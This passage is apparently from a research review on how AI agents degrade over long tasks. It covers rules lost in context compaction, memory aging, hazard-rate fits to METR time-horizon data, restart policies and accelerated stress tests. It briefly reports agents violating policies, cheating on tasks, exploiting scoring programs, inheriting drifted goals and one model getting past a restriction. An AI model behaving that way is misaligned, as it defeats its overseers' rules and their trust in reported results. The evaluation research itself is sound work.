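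*Governance Decay* (2026) provides better evidence that the omission itself causes the failure. None of seven models violated a policy that was in full view, but after one compaction they violated it in 30% of runs. For one model, GLM, a summary without the policy led to violations in 60% of runs, and putting the policy back into the same summary reduced this to zero. The rate depended mainly on which model wrote the summary. GLM's summaries led to violations in 7% to 13% of runs whichever agent used them, compared with 33% to 93% for summaries by DeepSeek or Claude models. A rate law for compaction would therefore need a separate constant for each summarising model, and probably for each kind of rule.

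### A growing memory store

A memory store can outlast any single context, so its faults can build up over months. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark for measuring this. Its six scenarios include a personal assistant and a company knowledge base. A program generates a long series of conversations containing facts, later changes to those facts, and similar facts that could cause confusion. Because the program generates the facts, it can check the agent's answers against them without a human or another model as judge.

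The study covered ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. The main runs had 50 sessions, with questions at ten points from session 8 onwards. Zhu and colleagues measured four kinds of loss:

- **Compression:** the share of facts that are no longer in memory at the end.
- **Interference:** the drop in accuracy on facts that are still there.
- **Revision:** the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an old value.
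- **Maintenance:** the extra share of stored facts lost when somebody replaces the model at session 30, compared with an identical run without the replacement.

These are some of the results with the model gpt-6-luna.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (keeps the raw text and searches it) | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| Summarize (keeps a running summary) | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
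| Consolidating (rewrites itself to fit a word limit) | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |
| Self-managed (the model edits its own notes) | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| SimpleMem (stores extracted facts and searches them) | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0% |

A wrong answer can therefore have different causes. The Consolidating system tracked facts that changed but lost nearly all the facts that stayed the same. Naive RAG lost nothing, but as similar entries accumulated, its searches often returned the wrong ones. The agent rarely replied that it didn't know, so an operator reading its fluent replies might not notice the decline. A stronger model helped most where the model itself wrote the memory, and much less where it only read search results.

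How an agent updates its memory also matters. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles that it could already solve without a memory. The model built a memory of lessons from these solutions, updating it after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When each update used all the solutions, the model still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. The damage therefore depends on how much of the original evidence the model sees at each update, as well as on the number of updates.

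Newer models showed a milder version of the same pattern when they managed their own memories. Their scores rose at first and then fell, so a test that stopped at the peak would have missed the decline. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of test puzzles without memory, reached 80% with it, and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than its score without memory.

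### Altered files and outside updates

An agent's work changes the conditions for its later work. A coding agent that writes a clumsy function on Monday may have to build on it on Thursday, even if it starts that day with a new context. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests this with 69 software tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the whole task in 18.5% of its attempts, although models often passed the individual steps.

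That low figure doesn't show that the code gets harder to work with, because an agent with an independent 84% chance of passing each of ten steps would complete about the same share of tasks. To detect aging, a tester could give agents the same late step twice, once on their own earlier code and once on a clean version written by someone else.

Updates are different because they happen on a particular date, when somebody replaces the model, edits the instructions or changes a tool, rather than building up as the agent works. In AgingBench's runs with Claude models, replacing the model made the Consolidating memory lose an additional 64% of its stored facts in one case and practically none in the other. Most of the systems that searched stored text or extracted facts were hardly affected. A tester can replace the model in a copy of the agent at any age instead of waiting for an update.

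### Choosing the clock

Tokens, steps, compactions and completed tasks are probably better measures of an agent's age than clock time, but they can give different results. In the experiment by Salle and colleagues, changing one setting altered the number of compactions roughly tenfold on the same tasks. If compaction is what erases a rule, two agents that have processed the same number of tokens can have very different ages.

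Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length, using nine older or smaller models. The models did the same operations with their full history, with a shortened history, or with all the instructions in one message. Success declined at about the same rate with the full history and the single message, and faster with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters and context length doesn't.

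The shortened history also removed information that the models may have needed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only its most recent turns improved its accuracy. The two results are compatible because that task needs only the latest total, and older turns mostly add old mistakes to the context.

Task length in human hours, the scale behind METR's time horizon, isn't a consistent measure of aging across domains either. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. In software engineering, average partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

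A tester can look for the right clock by changing one candidate while holding the others steady. For example, half the runs could compact twice as often as the rest. If both groups start breaking a rule after the same number of compactions but different numbers of steps, compactions are the better clock for that failure. Another failure in the same run may need a different clock.

### Cutting out the waiting

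If nothing relevant changes while an agent waits, a tester can remove the wait. Suppose an agent checks a shared mailbox every hour for a week and each check takes a minute. Run back to back, the 168 checks would take less than three hours, which gives an acceleration factor of 60. This is legitimate use-rate acceleration, as in the washing-machine test, provided the messages arrive in the same order and show the same dates as in the real week.

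AgingBench does something similar when it plays 50 sessions in a row, which would take about seven weeks for a user who talks to an assistant once a day. The possible speedup is much smaller for an agent that spends less time waiting. In Blahunka's night of coding, cutting every wait would have made the work about four times faster, or less if some of the waiting was for software tests that still have to run.

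Testing an agent against recorded interactions doesn't work when other people react to what it does. If the agent sends a supplier a confusing email on Monday, the supplier's reply on Wednesday will depend on that email, but the recording contains a reply to a different one. The tester could have another model play the supplier, but the result would then depend on how well that model imitates a real supplier's reaction.

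Outside data can also change during the wait. *Experience Rot* (2026) compares agents whose experience with a tool is still valid with agents whose experience is out of date. Agents with valid experience succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, while success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten, because agents with more practice relied more on what they had learned. In a replay against a frozen copy of the outside world, the agent would gain experience, but that experience would never go out of date.

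Some events follow the calendar, such as a password expiring or a month-end payment run. The tester can move the date forward on a private test server, but not on a bank's server. Replaying events faster than they would normally occur can also cause failures that would not happen in normal use. For example, a mail service might block an agent that makes a week's worth of requests in three hours.

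There is little evidence about how well agents handle waiting itself. *SentinelBench* (2026) includes tasks in which the agent must wait for its surroundings to change and notes that comparable benchmarks involve little or no waiting.

### How close each process is to a rate law

None of these processes has a rate law that anyone has checked against long ordinary runs, but some are closer than others.

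| What changes | Most plausible clock | What researchers know about the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar items in the context | Number of competing items | A roughly logarithmic decline in accuracy |
| The agent's own mistakes | Share of errors in the visible history | More errors lead to more errors, except in some thinking models |
| Compacted context | Number of compactions | Losses for a few rules, which don't fit a constant rate |
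| Memory store | Updates or competing entries | Curves that differ greatly between memory systems |
| Altered files | Perhaps the number of changes | No comparison with clean files |
| Outside updates | Calendar date | No rate, but a tester can apply an update directly |

Crowding in a searchable memory may be the easiest kind of aging to predict. In AgingBench's longer runs, Naive RAG became less accurate once a fact had more versions than a search returns. If a search returns ten entries and a price changes every week, an engineer can expect, without fitting a curve, that accuracy will start to fall after about ten weeks. The calculation is more like working out when the 787's counter would overflow than estimating how fast a chip corrodes.

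Most of the other processes lack a quantity that a tester could track before failure, the way LED makers track dimming. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) tested one suggested measure, whether entries in a failing memory become increasingly similar, and found that it did not predict collapse.

Even with a reliable law based on competing items, evaluators would still have to convert items into days of ordinary work. An agent that handles invoices from two suppliers with similar names may collect more confusing entries in a week than a travel assistant does in a year. The acceleration factor would therefore apply only to a particular agent in a particular job, and evaluators would have to measure how quickly that job produces competing items.

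## Does an agent's failure rate rise, fall or stay constant during a task?

An evaluator who has no rate law for any one kind of aging can still pool all failures and test whether they become more or less likely as a task goes on. If the hazard rate stays constant, the evaluator can use simple arithmetic to predict results on long tasks from results on short ones. Several researchers have studied this question using METR's time-horizon data, which record how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths.

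### How METR fits its curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that take a person between one second and 30 hours. For example, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours, and averaged the times of the successful attempts at each task. Researchers estimated the time for tasks that had no usable measurement. Each agent made about eight attempts at each task, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

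For each agent, METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs for the task. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a 60-minute horizon and a β of 1 succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

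The scores don't show when an attempt went wrong, so to get a hazard rate from them, an analyst has to treat success on a four-hour task as surviving for four hours, and the success curve as a survival curve. The hours also measure how long the task takes a human, not how long the agent runs.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant failure rate fits METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. If the rate is constant, an agent's time horizon is its half-life.

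A constant hazard makes sense if a long task is a chain of subtasks, the agent has to get every one right, and each minute of work is equally risky. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is closer to a quarter, but the difference is within the margin of error.

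People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. But the human data also mix people of different ability, which alone would flatten the curve. Ord noted in a footnote that the agents' curves could have a similar problem, because some tasks are probably harder per minute than others.

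### The case for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with Weibull curves. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail, and the effect is stronger for people. Better models had a lower hazard overall, but Hamilton found no clear relation between how good a model was and its k.

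In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February that agents probably don't have a half-life. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The choice of curve matters most for very short and very long tasks. In each row below, the success rate is 50% for tasks that take a person 60 minutes.

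| Curve | Task length with 99% success | Success at 4 hours | Success at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 52 seconds | 6% | practically 0 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 20% | 0.9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 0.04 seconds | 31% | 11% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 | 12 seconds | 25% | 7% |

An operator who needs 99% reliability would be much worse off with k = 0.6 than with a constant hazard, while one who can accept frequent failures on four-hour tasks would be better off. The third row uses the human value of k, which would imply that a skilled professional can work at 99% reliability for only 0.04 seconds. This figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the fit comes mostly from the middle of the curve and the formula determines the values at the ends.

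The data can't show which formula is right at the ends of the curve. Hamilton's Weibull curve was the better fit for seven models and METR's for another seven, yet Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. To measure a 99% horizon directly, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were unfair or wrongly scored, no model could reach 99% at any length.

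Even the 50% horizon depends partly on the formula. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried about a dozen ways of fitting the results for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. Reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. On groups of tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull curve did about as well as most of the logistic curves, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

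In one experiment in the note, METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. The fitted horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was now strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it crossed 50% later.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. Errors in task length generally make a fitted curve shallower, so they could explain part of the apparent fall in the hazard.

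### Why the curve can't settle the question

Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half the tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. An agent would succeed at 74% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that matched the one-hour figure would give only 5% at four hours. The pooled curve flattens because most failures on the high-hazard tasks happen early, just as a mixed batch of parts seems to improve with age because the weak parts fail first.

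*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. If METR's curve has a slope β of 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards reproduces it exactly, and so does some mixture of tasks whose hazards all rise. The curve shows only that the shape k within each task must be at least β. With a slope of 0.8, the hazard within tasks could fall slightly (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise steeply (k = 2). All three cases can produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

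The same limit applies to Hamilton's fits. A fitted k of 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6. In one of Zhao's simulations, each task had a constant hazard, but the tasks differed in difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results had a k of 0.53, lower than the values for the leading models.

METR's tasks do differ a great deal. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) looks at all the sets of runs in which one model attempted one task several times. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of these sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

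### Running the same task twice

Agreement between runs can reveal what the curve hides. In Zhao's model, the difficulty of a task multiplies its cumulative hazard by some number Z, so one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs of that task both succeed with the square of this probability:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run succeeds at a task 2^(1/k) times as long with the same Z. This is true for every Z, so it is also true of the average over all tasks. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If k = 2, they are as likely as one success on a task of about 85 minutes, and if k = 0.8, on one of about 143 minutes. The evaluator can therefore find k from the task length at which the single-run success rate falls to the two-run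 rate.

A single run succeeds half the time on tasks at the agent's horizon. With a slope of 0.8, two runs of the same task both succeed 33% of the time if k = 0.8, 36% if k = 1 and 43% if k = 2.

Two runs of the same task agree more often when k is higher, because each task's own curve is then steeper than the pooled curve. Such steep curves can average into a shallow one only if the tasks differ widely in difficulty, in which case most tasks are either easy enough for both runs to succeed or hard enough for both to fail.

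GPT-5's results roughly indicate the size of this effect. If it succeeds half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, two runs will both succeed on about 42% of all the tasks in that range, which would put k between 1 and 2. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. The ordinary horizon was about 2.3 times as long as this in METR's first data release and 2.4 times as long in the second. With a constant hazard, it would be four times as long. In Zhao's model, these averages correspond to a k of about 1.6.

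### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to both releases, the original 170 tasks and the 228 tasks of January 2026, and concentrated on models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes (five in the first release and ten in the second). Runs launched together might succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault, so the most careful version of the analysis compares only runs from different batches. The table shows those results converted into k, with 95% intervals. A dash means there was no estimate of this kind.

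| Model | k, first release | k, second release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.7 (1.3 to 5.1) | – |
| o3 | 2.6 (1.3 to 5.8) | 2.2 (1.1 to 4.7) |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 (1.9 to 8.1) | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 (1.3 to 6.2) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 (1.6 to 33) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.7) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.9 (1.03 to 3.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.8 (0.95 to 3.6) |

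All five intervals in the first release lie above 1, as do three of the five in the second. This points to a rising hazard, the opposite of what Hamilton's fits suggested. The releases share 155 tasks and some runs, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The result is weaker when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. Three of the five leading models in the first release still have intervals for k above 1, but none of the ten in the second release does. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the second release that take eight hours or more, so the restriction removes most of the longest tasks. Across all 20 models in that release, the median estimate of k fell only from about 1.5 to 1.3. Some of the change may therefore come from wider intervals, but Zhao could not identify the cause.

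In the analyses offered as formal evidence, Zhao found no model whose interval for k was entirely below 1. The intervals are wide, so the hazard could still be falling.

These estimates depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. METR's formula must describe the pooled curve correctly, and the spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks. The number of runs must not depend on difficulty in a way that changes with task length. The runs of a task must also be independent once its difficulty is fixed. A correlation between runs of 0.57 to 0.77 would lower the first release's estimates to k = 1, and a correlation of 0.26 to 0.65 would do the same for the second release. Comparing different batches removes correlation within a batch but not correlation shared by all batches.

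### Is a long task a short one continued?

Even if all those assumptions hold, k describes what happens during a task only if a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for three more hours. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can't be used to test it, because each task has only one length.

There are good reasons to doubt it. The first minute of speeding up the trading program probably has little in common with looking up a fact on Wikipedia. Long tasks may need harder ideas from the start, so a k above 1 might only mean that difficulty grows faster from task to task than the time a person needs. An agent would then fail more often at four-hour tasks even if its hazard never rose during any run.

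Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's difficulty doesn't grow evenly with the time it takes humans. When they let the relation bend instead of forcing it to be a straight line on a logarithmic scale, their curves predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures. Difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs again. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. The flat stretch probably means that METR's 20-minute tasks aren't much harder than its 3-minute ones. Reading it as a survival curve would instead imply that an agent that survives the first two minutes is almost safe for the next 28. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relation could be flat or steep again for tasks longer than the current ones.

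Another set of results can support opposite conclusions. Khanal and colleagues found that the average success rate of ten open models fell from 76% on their shortest tasks to 52% on their longest. They concluded that reliability drops faster than independent errors would predict, which suggests a rising hazard. But if the hazard were constant for each minute a human would need, and 76% of attempts survived five minutes, less than 1% would survive two hours. Measured in human time, success fell far more slowly than a constant hazard predicts.

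They also report that DeepSeek V3's rate of early failure rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones. This is some evidence against the prefix assumption. If long tasks began like short ones, early failures should be equally common in both, unless "early" covers a longer stretch of a longer task.

An evaluator could avoid the assumption by building each task in several lengths. Versions might stop after one, two and four hours of work, with several runs of each. Zhao recommends this kind of experiment. The evaluator could also insert mistakes at known points, which would help separate differences between tasks from self-conditioning, the tendency of an agent's earlier errors to cause new ones.

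Studies that follow individual steps give some direct evidence. Mittal reports a hazard that accelerates during a run, though mostly in older or smaller models. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such evidence, GPT-4's code edits in one agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This difference may be partly because failed edits are more common on hard tasks.

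*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a simple model in which the hazard rises and then levels off. An agent without a mistake has some chance of making one at each step. An agent with a mistake may correct it, fail because of it, or carry it to the next step. If the chance of a new mistake is 2% per step, and an agent with a mistake has a 10% chance of failing and a 30% chance of correcting it at each step, the hazard starts at zero and soon settles at about 0.5% per step. If the chance of correction is only 10%, the hazard settles at about 1%. An evaluator who knew that real agents behaved like this could start measuring after the first few dozen steps and extrapolate from there with a constant hazard. Compaction or a growing memory store could still raise the hazard later.

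### Predicting long tasks from short ones

An agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 69% of eight-hour tasks if k = 0.6, 43% if k = 1 and about 0.1% if k = 2.

If the hazard falls because each run becomes safer, an agent that has worked well on a project for an hour is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first. If the hazard falls because the test mixes easy and hard tasks, a good first hour only shows that the project is probably one of the easier ones. In either case, a company with a thousand varied jobs could use the pooled curve if its jobs resemble the test tasks. For a single long project, it would do better to estimate the hazard from similar projects.

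The evidence so far doesn't justify assuming that the hazard falls during a task. A constant hazard is a reasonable starting point for short extrapolations, but Zhao's results suggest it may be too optimistic for long ones.

### When to restart an agent

Restarting can mean handing a half-finished job to a fresh agent or discarding the work and beginning again. A handover helps if the hazard rises during a run and the new agent receives everything it needs. For equally difficult one-hour tasks that an agent completes half the time, splitting each task into two half-hour runs raises the success rate to 71% if k = 2, leaves it at 50% if k = 1, and lowers it to 40% if k = 0.6. But if k = 0.6 only reflects differences between tasks that each have a constant hazard, splitting doesn't change the success rate, because the second agent faces the same task. Differences between tasks also reduce the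 gain from a rising hazard. With k = 2 within each task and a pooled slope of 0.8, splitting raises the success rate only from 50% to 57%.

Restarting from scratch is harder to justify. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 runs by coding agents, with many attempts at the same tasks. They trained programs to predict from a run's first 20,000 tokens whether it would fail. The programs could tell easy tasks from hard ones to some extent, but they did no better than chance at telling which of two attempts at the same task would succeed. A prediction of failure therefore mostly means that the task is hard, and it will still be hard after a restart. Letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting it in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and threshold tested.

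*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) argues that an operator should restart only if a new attempt is more likely than the current one to finish within the remaining budget. Accurate failure prediction alone therefore doesn't settle whether to restart. In the paper's calculation, a monitor that is right 90% of the time can lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35, depending entirely on how likely the new attempt is to succeed. The paper also uses a different hazard, the chance that an unfinished attempt will finish at the next step. A fall in this hazard favours a restart because the current attempt is becoming less promising, whereas a fall in the hazard of failure favours continuing.

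Keeping some of the work can make a restart more useful. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a method that stops runs that look likely to fail, clears the context, and offers the new agent the old code edits, which it may use or ignore. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a result in which the method raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% for restarting from scratch.

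After a failed attempt, the operator has no progress to protect and only has to decide whether to clear the context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives an example with a 76% chance of success from a clean start and an 11% chance once a failed attempt is in the context. At those rates, three attempts solve 81% of tasks if they share a context and 99% if each starts clean. The 99% is probably too high for real work, since it assumes that every task is equally hard, and repeated clean starts don't help on a task that the agent always fails.

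### Screening tasks instead of agents

If most of the variation lies between tasks, an operator can screen the tasks. For example, someone who needs the same kind of report every week could have an agent produce it once, check the result, and give the job to a person if the agent fails. This resembles burn-in, with tasks as the units being screened, and it works only if the agent performs consistently when it repeats a task.

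*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) shows that this consistency differs greatly between models. It describes testing agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of single runs, and its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on a randomly chosen task was 47%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 0.002%. These figures imply that after succeeding once at a task, the model had about an 80% chance of succeeding in all of the next 19 runs.

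For the older GPT-5.2, the corresponding figures were 46% for a single run and 12% for 20 in a row, so after one success the next 19 would all succeed only about a quarter of the time. A single trial would therefore be a fairly good screen for GPT-6 Astra but a poor one for GPT-5.2. Even a good screen applies only to repeats of the same task, so a report that takes four times as long might need a new trial.

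### Task failure and misbehaviour

All of these hazards concern failure to complete a task, which may be harmless. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that in half of them the agent had given up too early. METR scores such a run the same way as one in which an agent deletes somebody's files. An agent can also complete a task while breaking a rule that the scoring program doesn't check. METR looks for runs that exploit the scoring program itself and may rescore them, so only some misconduct counts as failure.

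A failure may also show up some time after it began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which errors typically started early and showed symptoms late. A rule violation, however, may do harm as soon as it happens. An evaluator who cares about violations would have to record when each one occurs and estimate their hazard separately, measuring time in units such as steps or compactions.

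The two hazards can move in opposite directions. Greater persistence probably makes a model less likely to fail at long tasks, but it also led OpenAI's long-running model to get past a restriction.

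## Ways to make long-run failures arrive sooner

An evaluator who can't wait for long runs, and doesn't trust short ones to predict them, could try to make the agent fail sooner. In 2021, Hong and colleagues described three ways to do this with AI systems. A tester can raise the use rate, for example by driving an automated car 200 miles a day instead of 20. The tester can also make the inputs harder, for example by giving a face-recognition system pairs of identical twins or images altered to fool it. The third way is to make the operating environment harsher by taking the system outside the conditions its training data covered.

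Hong and colleagues doubt that testers can speed up aging, because software usually doesn't age. That may be reasonable for a classifier that handles each picture separately. But a leaking web server does age, in that it degrades the longer it runs, and an agent with a growing context or memory store may too.

They add that "the key step is to model the acceleration factor", which links the test results to normal use. This is easy for the car. If wear depends on miles driven, the factor is 10. It is much harder for the twins. Testing on twins doesn't age the system, so to predict how often a system that confuses 5% of twin pairs would fail at an airport, the tester needs to know how often twins turn up there.

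In September 2026, Pan and colleagues applied the same three methods to agents. Their stressors include web content written to trap an agent, corrupted memory, tools it has no permission to use, and injected faults such as crashes, missing replies and wrong values. The aim is to see how the agent degrades and whether the system around it detects the damage, contains it and recovers. This approach is closer to HALT than to an accelerated life test. Pan and colleagues want field observations to confirm the results from simulated tasks and constructed faults before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates.

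### An accelerated test of an image classifier

Pan and colleagues summarise one laboratory accelerated test, which Faddi and colleagues ran on a program that sorts small photographs into ten categories. To stress the program, Faddi and colleagues altered the photographs at several strengths, using two standard methods of changing pixels to cause errors. They counted a failure whenever the program put an altered photograph in the wrong category. They kept retraining the program during the test and fitted reliability growth models to the number of errors.

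The models tracked the classifier's errors better when they included the strength and mix of the attacks. Accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered as the classifier adapted. The test therefore shows how well the classifier performs under stated levels of attack, but it doesn't estimate how many ordinary photographs the classifier would sort before making a mistake. It probably couldn't, because ordinary photographs don't contain a weaker version of the same attack.

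A stressor for an agent would be more like heat if it sped up something that also accumulates in ordinary runs, such as mistakes or compactions. The tester would then need to apply it at several levels, as in any accelerated life test, and preferably check the prediction against some ordinary runs.

### Filling the context

The simplest stressor is extra text, which gives an agent at step 5 a context as long as it would normally have at step 5,000. This works as an accelerated test only if context length causes the failures.

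The evidence for that is weak. When Mittal compared full and shortened histories, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by 50% with the shortened one, but the shortened one also lacked useful information.

The number of steps had a large effect in Mittal's one task with tools, in which an agent followed a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of 2 or 4 links, but its success rate fell to 87% with 8 links and 13% with 16. Filler text would not reproduce this drop, because the agent has to take the steps.

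Similar items are a more promising stressor than filler because, in the experiments on tracking changing values, accuracy fell steadily as the number of similar items grew. An evaluator could load a month's worth of similar supplier names into a context within minutes, then see whether the agent pays the wrong supplier.

### Putting errors into the history

A tester can also insert mistakes into the record of an agent's earlier steps. The self-conditioning experiments did this with several different proportions of wrong answers.

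An agent can pick up a wrong goal from a history, as well as wrong answers. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents that had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to that goal when the experimenters pressed them directly to abandon it. But when they received the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often adopted its behaviour and did not return to the original goal.

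This is a useful warning for anyone who hands a job from one model to another. It is less useful as an accelerated test, because a strong agent might seldom produce such a history itself. To convert the result into ordinary running time, the tester would need to know how long the agent's own runs take to reach the same state, and measuring that may require the long runs the test was meant to replace.

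### Forcing frequent compaction

Evaluators can force more compactions by starting each one earlier. Agent systems usually wait until the context is 90% to 95% full. Salle and colleagues tried starting at levels as low as 160,000 tokens. For a model with room for a million tokens, starting at that level means nearly six times as many compactions as usual for the same amount of text.

If the number of compactions alone determined when a rule disappeared, the acceleration factor for that failure would be six, but nobody has shown that it does. A rule's chance of surviving may also depend on whether the model is summarising 160,000 tokens or 900,000.

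Summaries lost more rules as compactions accumulated, and by the thirtieth an average of 2.65 of the three rules in the programming task were missing. But this average combines models that differed widely. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules on average, those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The GPT models compacted often, so they may account for most of the late compactions, which could make the pooled curve rise more steeply than the curve for any one model.

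The type of instruction matters too. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users gave 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. These types would probably need different acceleration factors, as oxide defects and photoresist flaws in a chip do.

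More compaction doesn't make every failure arrive sooner. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when compaction started at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 or more, but GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. Agents that cheated on the programming task started before the first compaction, so losing a rule in compaction can't explain why they began.

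### Contradictory and persistent users

Repeated objections to a correct answer put a model under growing pressure and accumulate in its context. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analysed 36,951 turns from such conversations with nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Each conversation started from an academic question that the model had answered correctly. Up to eight hostile messages followed, such as misleading hints, emotional appeals, rudeness, or claims that an expert disagreed. The first inconsistent answer counted as the failure.

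The study compared two models of how stress affects failure. In a proportional-hazards model, stress multiplies the hazard by the same amount in every round. In an accelerated-failure-time model, stress divides the time to failure by a constant, as heat is assumed to do for a lamp. One of the main measures of stress was how much each user message differed in meaning from the one before, which a program calculated from the text.

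For GPT-4o, abrupt changes in meaning multiplied the time to failure by about 0.15, an acceleration factor of nearly 7 in the terms used for lamps. The factor compares hostile conversations with more and less abrupt changes. It can't convert hostile rounds into an equivalent number of ordinary rounds, because the study had no ordinary conversations to check a prediction against.

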